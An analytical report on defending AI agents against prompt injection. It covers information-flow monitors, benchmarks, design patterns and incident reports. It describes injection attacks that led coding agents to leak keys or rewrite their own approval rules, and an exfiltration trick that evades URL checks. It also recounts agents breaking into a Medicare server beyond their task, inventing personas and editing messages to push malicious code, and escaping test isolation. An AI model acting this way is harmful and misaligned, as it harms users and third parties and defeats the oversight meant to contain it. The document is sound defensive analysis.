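Some tasks require the agent to know what an email says. Suppose the user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can ask a quarantined model whether there is a request and restrict its answer to yes or no. The planning model sees only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model puts the details in another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar. An attacker can falsify the answer or the details, but cannot use a single yes or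 no to give the planning model a new instruction.

Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept such an answer in a consequential action because it carries only one bit of information. The number of bits indicates how hard it is to hide an instruction in the answer, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a false answer can do. If the question is "Has this invoice been approved?", a false yes can release a payment of any size. The builder still has to consider what the agent will do with each answer.

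### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, which is now an old model, using the AgentDojo attack that worked best against it. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 21 times against FIDES with its checks switched off, and never against FIDES with them on.

AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against the full system, all in Slack, while the researchers counted none. They examined the discrepancies and dismissed them. In some cases AgentDojo had counted an action that the monitor blocked. In others, the attacker had made the agent send a message that the policy allowed, or had altered some text without changing the agent's plan. The researchers' count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though a user whose agent posts an attacker's message in Slack might call that a successful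 attack.

The researchers also knew the attacks when they labeled the data, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A builder doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, and could easily trust one that someone later learns to exploit.

The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
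| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, with labels and checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with labels and checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than the basic agent in the second row, which has the same checks but cannot hide text in variables. Across the four environments, the average share of tasks completed falls from about 84% with the unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES. Hiding the text therefore recovers some of the usefulness that the checks remove, but adding FIDES to an unprotected agent still reduces the number of completed tasks by about two fifths.

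Part of this loss came from the model, which confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that tainted the conversation. A better model makes fewer such mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably do even better.

A better model cannot recover the rest. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for instance to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the monitor blocks the payment, as the policy requires. A rule based only on where text came from must treat these instructions and a prompt injection alike, because both reach the agent through a document.

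The guarantee is also limited, because FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another but not what an observer could infer from the order in which the agent uses its tools. To prevent such inferences, the system would have to forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

### A proof for actions and a measurement for text

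*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates what can be proved about a system from what can only be measured. The design ranks four sources of text: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the web. A value made from several sources takes the lowest rank among them. A fixed program chooses the operation from the highest-ranking source and allows an outside action only if the inputs that control that action rank high enough.

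Because there are only a few ranks, a computer could check the rules case by case. It tried 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which a low-ranking source changed the operation or authorised an action. A short mathematical argument extends the result to inputs of any length. The proof covers the program's rules and does not depend on the model.

The proof treats low-ranking text as material for an action, not as something that controls it. The protection therefore depends on which inputs the builder counts as controlling. For the plumber's invoice, the builder would have to count the account number as controlling, because otherwise the thief could change it without breaking any rule that the proof covers.

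Text that the model writes for the user has no such guarantee. To protect it, the same model first rewrites each untrusted source as plain facts, without any commands. A wrapper then marks each source with its rank and a random code that an attacker cannot guess. With an unmodified Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model, these steps raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. In one failure, the operator asked for a summary of the relationship between two characters, but the model followed an injected instruction and replied with a haiku.

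When another model adapted its attacks to the defence, the system resisted 87% of them. The test had only 30 scenarios, so the true figure could plausibly be from 70% to 95%, and the difference from 94% may be chance. Shkolnikov puts the loss in quality at about 4%, but this is also uncertain because it reflects a drop from 23 good answers to 22 on 30 ordinary tasks.

Unlike a haiku, a false summary might do harm if a doctor or an accountant acts on it. The monitor would record no forbidden action, because the person would have taken the action.

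### Newer tests

AgentDojo can no longer show whether a defence works on the newest models, because they resist all of its ready-made attacks without any added defence. *APPA* (2026) leaves it out for this reason.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the benchmark harder by adding an adaptive attacker, a language model that guesses what kind of defence it is facing. The attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, which a real thief could find out by checking whether the money had arrived. The filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent near zero, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, did the same against adaptive attacks.

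One would expect this if rules about actions don't depend on how an attacker phrases a request. But Ma and colleagues also found that most of the ten defences they tested either lost considerable usefulness or were insecure.

Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever some document said than when the user specified the action, even if the document supplied the details. Real users often leave details out because they want the agent to fill them in.

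*APPA* tries to keep agents useful when its monitor blocks their actions. It gives the agent a plan for reaching the goal in a permitted way, or splits off a branch of the task. In tests on three models, none of 720 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed between 64% and 77% of their tasks. Comparable agents without the protection completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded. On another benchmark, removing the recovery plans cut the share of completed tasks to 35%, and removing the branches cut it to 56.5%, but still no attacks succeeded. An agent's usefulness may therefore depend as much on how the monitor responds after refusing an action as on how often it refuses.

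Zero successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. It is also hard to tell how much the monitor contributed when the model itself refuses many attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) isolates the monitor's contribution by giving it the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already been persuaded. This is a sensible way to test any gate, since a gate that works only when the model also resists is not a security boundary.

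### Simpler designs and what they give up

Some applications don't need an interpreter that tracks labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can provide reliable guarantees, so each design limits what the agent can do in order to protect against attacks.

| Design | What an attacker can still do | What the user gives up |
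|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list and never sees the results | Nothing, through the data that the actions return | Requests that nobody foresaw, and any follow-up based on the results |
| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything | Change the contents of a planned action | Changing the plan in light of what the agent reads |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get one document misjudged | Tasks that need free comparison of documents |
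| Dual LLM: one model plans and another reads | Falsify the text that the reader returns | A planner that can respond to what the text says |
| Code, then execute: the planner writes a program | Falsify values that the program uses | Tasks that the planner cannot write out in advance |
| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the search that the prompt started | Answers that reflect the details of the question |

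An attacker can sometimes do harm using only the commands in a fixed plan. Suppose an assistant that tidies files commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An attacker's text could still make it find the user's private files and move them to a public folder.

Map-reduce works better for some jobs. If an assistant has to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate model can look at each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could do the same with an ordinary fake invoice. The malicious file cannot make the assistant read other files or send them elsewhere.

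In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent, the agent receives external code only as a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. This format would remove most instructions embedded in the code, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

David C recommends a simpler rule, which he credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a plumber may request a payment but may not make one with the user's money, so the same limits apply to an assistant that has read the plumber's email.

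The rule is easy to remember and needs no special software, but it can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes if a builder applies it to everything the model has read. The ordinary agent with labels and checks in the FIDES experiment nearly followed this rule, because it lost permission to take consequential actions once it had read untrusted text. It completed 20% of the Slack tasks instead of 93%. Its completion rate on travel tasks did not fall, because many of the travel tools could safely run after the agent had read untrusted text. The rule therefore works well for an agent whose reading and spending are separate jobs, but poorly for an all-purpose assistant.

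David C also advises builders to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A gate makes this logging easier because each refusal leaves a record. An attacker who practises on the real system therefore risks raising an alarm.

### Checking outgoing links

A builder can also check what the agent sends out. OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of a source, through which an attacker influences the agent, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous if an attacker controls it. Its Safe Url check covers one sink, the agent's ability to open web addresses, because an address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the site.

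OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted websites would not be enough, because many trusted sites forward visitors to other addresses. A link can therefore begin at a reputable site and end at the attacker's. A strict list would also raise many false alarms, and people would learn to click through the warnings.

OpenAI compares the exact address with an index of public web pages. A separate program builds the index by crawling the web like a search engine, without access to any user's conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent may load it automatically. If not, the agent looks for another source, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to load the page. An address that contains someone's private data is unlikely to be in the index, because nobody would have published it beforehand.

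An attacker could still get a secret past this check. They could publish 26 pages, one for each letter, wait for the index to record them, and then persuade an agent to open them in an order that spells out a password. Each address would pass the check. OpenAI says it watches for attempts at evasion, and limiting the number or pattern of requests would slow this attack. The check also doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy, so an agent could open a page without leaking data and still be misled by false information on it.

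### Who writes the rules

All these monitors enforce rules that someone has to write. Bhattarai and Vu consider this the most serious objection to their proposal. They concede that no program can decide in general whether a sequence of actions is safe, but reply that the gate only has to enforce what people have decided, which is easier. They would start with cautious rules and accept that these will sometimes block legitimate work.

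This is reasonable for a refund desk, because the shop knows in advance what a refund is and how large it may be. It is harder for an all-purpose agent. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast such an agent with a phone app, whose developer knows what the app is for and can request suitable permissions. The agent's job changes with each request. If a programmer tells it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where teams keep track of their work, it needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box.

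Now the programmer asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent needs different permissions, but it has already read text on the page that strangers may have written. The system could erase the agent's memory and work out new permissions from the request alone, which is secure, but the agent would lose the context of its earlier work. And if the issue depends on another one, a helpful agent would read that too, although the user never mentioned it. Following the link could help the user or could mean an attack has succeeded, depending on who wrote the link and how far it takes the agent from the original task.

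A language model could write the rules for each task. This would give a probabilistic component control over the rules, but the risk depends largely on what the model reads. If it sees only the user's request, it may still write a bad rule by mistake, but a stranger's email cannot steer it into doing so. Someone would still have to measure how often its rules were too loose, and a fixed spending cap should stay outside its control.

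Rules also have to be able to refer to what an action does. A rule can restrict `send_money` by its recipient and amount. An agent that controls a computer through its screen produces only clicks and keystrokes, and no sensible rule can allow or forbid a click based on its position on the screen. A monitor is therefore hardest to build for these agents, although they badly need one. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often in this setting than in a restricted coding environment.

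Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for browser agents. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser eventually sends the website a message specifying the action, such as posting a comment or placing an order. ceLLMate applies its rules to these messages. It needs website developers to explain what their messages mean, and they may have little reason to do so for somebody else's agent.

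### Approval by the user

When the rules don't settle a case, most designs ask the user to decide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful person may miss an attack. For example, a draft email can carry secrets in characters that the screen doesn't display. Asking for approval at every step also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

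Willison agrees that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely. He prefers an automatic mode for coding agents that selects which actions to stop, though he notes that it would have failed to stop the action in 11% of reported cases. Both the person and the automatic mode are probabilistic components, and neither provides a security boundary.

A monitor can make user approval more useful by requesting it less often. In the plumber example, it can pay known accounts without approval and request it only when an account number is new. The request can show the old and new account numbers side by side and include an instruction to call the plumber at a phone number already on file. None of these experiments measured whether users would make the call. If they approve a thief's account without calling, the thief gets the money, up to the bank's cap.

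## Incident reports

An incident report can show that a failure is possible outside a researcher's experiment, and often which safeguard was missing. It can't give a failure rate, because some victims don't report attacks and nobody counts the systems that weren't harmed. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer, told MPs that many serious cyberattacks are never reported to the authorities. He said he had reason to believe that two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them.

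Reports about AI agents are selective too. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover recent incidents at OpenAI, so disclosure depends largely on the company. Companies also find more incidents when they look for them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found the incidents it disclosed by auditing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's first incident became public. So a company that reports many incidents may have less safe agents, or it may have searched harder.

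### The video call at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design and engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but then joined a video call with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues. Police said that everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person's face and voice, and that the criminals had worked from video and audio they found on YouTube, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported.

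The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, the South China Morning Post reported. The transfers totaled HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). According to Tech Monitor, Arup told the *Financial Times* that nobody had compromised its internal systems. The criminals did not need to break in because someone with the authority to make payments was doing what they asked.

That employee was able to make 15 transfers, averaging US$1.7 million each, to accounts that the criminals had supplied. Any approval rules Arup had stopped none of these transfers. The call may have felt like independent confirmation, but this was a common-cause failure because the same criminals controlled all the apparent colleagues, who were therefore bound to agree.

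The fraud came to light when the employee raised the transaction with headquarters, according to Dezeen. The criminals didn't control this check, but it came after the money had gone. A payment program could have held every transfer to a new account until someone at headquarters confirmed it. A limit of US$1 million a week on new accounts would also have reduced the loss by about 96%, however convincing the deepfakes were.

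### The attack on Marks and Spencer

Norman told MPs that attackers got into M&S's systems on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a particular person, with that person's details, and their entry partly involved another company. Norman did not say whom they deceived. *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026), a reconstruction by Databarracks, which sells recovery services, lists better service-desk checks among its lessons, so it may have been someone who could reset a password and so give a stranger a working login.

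About 50,000 people use M&S's systems, and Norman pointed out that an attacker needs to be lucky with only one of them. He advised companies to assume that attackers can get in, and the phishing trials also suggest that they can. M&S lacked a limit on what an intruder could reach once inside. Its mixture of old and new systems, with many connections between them, was hard to divide into separate compartments.

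M&S discovered the intruders on 19 April and shut down many of its own systems to protect them. Its corporate affairs director said the attack had left more than half of the systems unaffected. But M&S took no online orders for more than six weeks, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025). The company estimated that the attack would cost £300 million in profit and expected to recover up to half of that, partly from insurance. The attackers also took customers' and employees' names and email addresses, but not bank account data, according to the accountants' body ICAEW.

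A cap on payments would have helped Arup but not M&S, whose £300 million estimate was for lost trade. (M&S declined to say whether it had paid a ransom.) M&S needed a limit on how many systems an attacker could reach from one login, which is expensive to add to a business that has to keep running. Norman thought a retailer could never have completely watertight compartments. By contrast, he said banks probably pay for three times the computing capacity they need to have backups.

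M&S had instead limited its own loss by changing its insurance a year earlier, so that it paid for small losses itself and the insurers covered catastrophic ones. This changes who pays for an attack but doesn't reduce the harm, and it doesn't help customers whose details the attackers took.

### Eleven attacks on AI agents

Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 attacks, all on real products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and several coding agents. For each attack, they name the security principles the product violated. The counts below follow their descriptions of the individual attacks, which differ in a few places from their summary table.

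| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Untrusted text does not direct sensitive actions, and secrets do not reach outsiders | 11 |
| Least privilege | A component has only the access that its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The system checks every sensitive action | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | An attacker cannot alter the trusted computing base | 3 |
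| Human weak link | Security does not depend on someone resisting a lie | 1 |

The 11 out of 11 for secure information flow is not very surprising, because in nearly all of these attacks someone planted text for a model to read, and an agent that acts on a stranger's text violates secure information flow almost by definition. Christodorescu and colleagues also chose the attacks to show a variety of weaknesses, so the other counts do not measure how common each weakness is among agents in general.

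The second row is more useful to a builder. In six attacks, the agent had access it did not need for the task. Removing that access would have prevented or reduced the harm even if the model still followed the attacker's instructions.

One of the six was an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its designers had placed a fixed rule between the model and the computer that made the agent ask the user before running many of the commands that can send data to unknown places. An attacker hid an instruction in a code file. The agent read the file, followed the instruction, opened another file containing secret keys and sent the keys to the attacker. It never asked the user, because the designers had mistakenly included a command that could send data out in the list of commands that needed no approval.

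The attack succeeded because the model wrongly obeyed the file, the agent could read keys that it may not have needed, and the rule had a gap. Fixing any one of these problems would have stopped this attack. The gap was in the deterministic part of the design, which was there because the designers did not fully trust the model.

The coding agent Amp had a more basic flaw. It could edit its own settings, including the list of commands it could run without approval, so an attacker's text could make the model rewrite the rules meant to contain it. An agent must not be able to change a reference monitor's rules or its code. The attack on another coding tool, Cursor, worked only if a developer had turned off approval requests, as people do when they tire of answering them.

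### The Australian Medicare portal

The most serious agent incidents of 2026 happened without anyone planting an instruction. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

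OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

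The agent erred, since a request to research medical spending doesn't authorise breaking into a server. Its permissions were also too broad. It only needed to read published statistics, but it could send anything to a government server. The portal's own barrier failed too, because a software defect let outsiders run commands on it.

Services Australia had not chosen to use the agent, but it had to investigate the breach and repair the portal. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The government made the breach public two weeks after the email, and Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might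 also have been affected.

### Agents on the live internet

The best-documented case comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

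In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Incident reports usually lack a failure rate. Here the rate is ten in 122 runs, but it applies only to this exercise. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by the intended route.

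AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, but it had not told them to leave real people alone either, because it had not thought models with this kind of training needed that instruction. AISI also can't be sure when the agents were treating the internet as real and when they were treating it as part of the exercise. How badly the agents erred is therefore debatable, but their permissions were certainly too wide. AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools, which they could have done without being able to open accounts or write to strangers.

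No agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this kind of incident an authority failure, in which an agent goes beyond its task using access it already has. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which the agent defeats the controls around it. His example of a containment failure is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had got around a test's isolation controls. Stronger isolation would help against a containment failure, but AISI's agents had used access that AISI had left open.

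People were the last safeguard in both incidents, with opposite results. At AISI, a general security alert led staff to the agents' activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and they stopped all the runs within about an hour. The maintainer had no technical barrier to rely on, and AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June, weeks before the breach. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test did not need to stop.

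Some barriers fail because people misconfigure them. OpenAI reported that a configuration mistake gave its models access to the public internet during tests by outside laboratories. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

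AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. By the time it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) on 1 October, it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It now wants containment that does not depend on the model staying within its limits.

### When the fixed rule has a defect

Putting a deterministic barrier around every agent does not remove the need to worry about the model, because the program that enforces the barrier can be flawed. The Medicare portal, an ordinary program, is an example. An attack that works once on such a program will usually work again, as it would on a model at temperature zero, until somebody repairs the program.

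Such defects used to take a lot of work to find, which protected a lot of faulty software. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned in November 2026 that attackers can now discover and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a much larger scale. He pointed out that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Those fixes help defenders, but they also show how many defects had survived decades of expert examination.

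AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, provides the clearest measurement. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest that AISI has built. It has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier networks, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help, at a median cost of $168. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

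The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that an OpenAI customer could do the same to a real company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports an earlier outside test, concluded that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

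Still, all twelve runs succeeded. If they were independent, the true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, whereas M&S took two days to notice its intruders.

Criminals can use AI in attacks without waiting for the strongest models. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said in late November that it had seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, many of them with cheap open models. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses.

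This evidence is weaker against a small reference monitor than against a company network. Zero Energy contains many programs and settings, any of which might have a flaw, while a monitor that checks payments against a list could be short enough for engineers to examine every line. They can also prove some of its properties and use the same AI models to search it for defects before an attacker does. As with SQL injection, they can usually remove a defect completely once they find it. So a deterministic monitor remains a better security boundary than a second model. But it also depends on an operating system, a network and correct configuration, and the proof may cover none of these.

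A monitor may also have to withstand attacks from the model running inside it. If an attacker's email steered a model that can break into a company network, the model might look for a defect in the monitor instead of just proposing a forbidden action. Public models have safeguards that should make them refuse, but those safeguards are probabilistic. So if the monitor has a defect that the model could find, the monitor's security depends partly on the model refusing to attack it.

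A design that relies on one barrier thus has a weakness even if the barrier is deterministic. Suppose the payment assistant's user has £20,000 in the bank, and there is a 5% chance that an attacker will find a usable defect in the monitor during the year. If nothing else limits payments, the expected loss is £1,000. With the bank's cap of £200 a month, and a user who notices the theft within the month, it is £10. Now suppose cheaper attacks raise the chance to 50%:

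| Chance that the monitor fails | Expected loss without the cap | Expected loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £1,000 | £10 |
| 50% | £10,000 | £100 |

The cap greatly reduces the losses if the monitor is broken, though it does not make the monitor harder to break. It works only if whatever disables the monitor does not also disable the cap. If both run on the same server, one operating system defect could disable them together, so the bank should enforce the cap on its own computers, and the assistant should have no login that can raise it.
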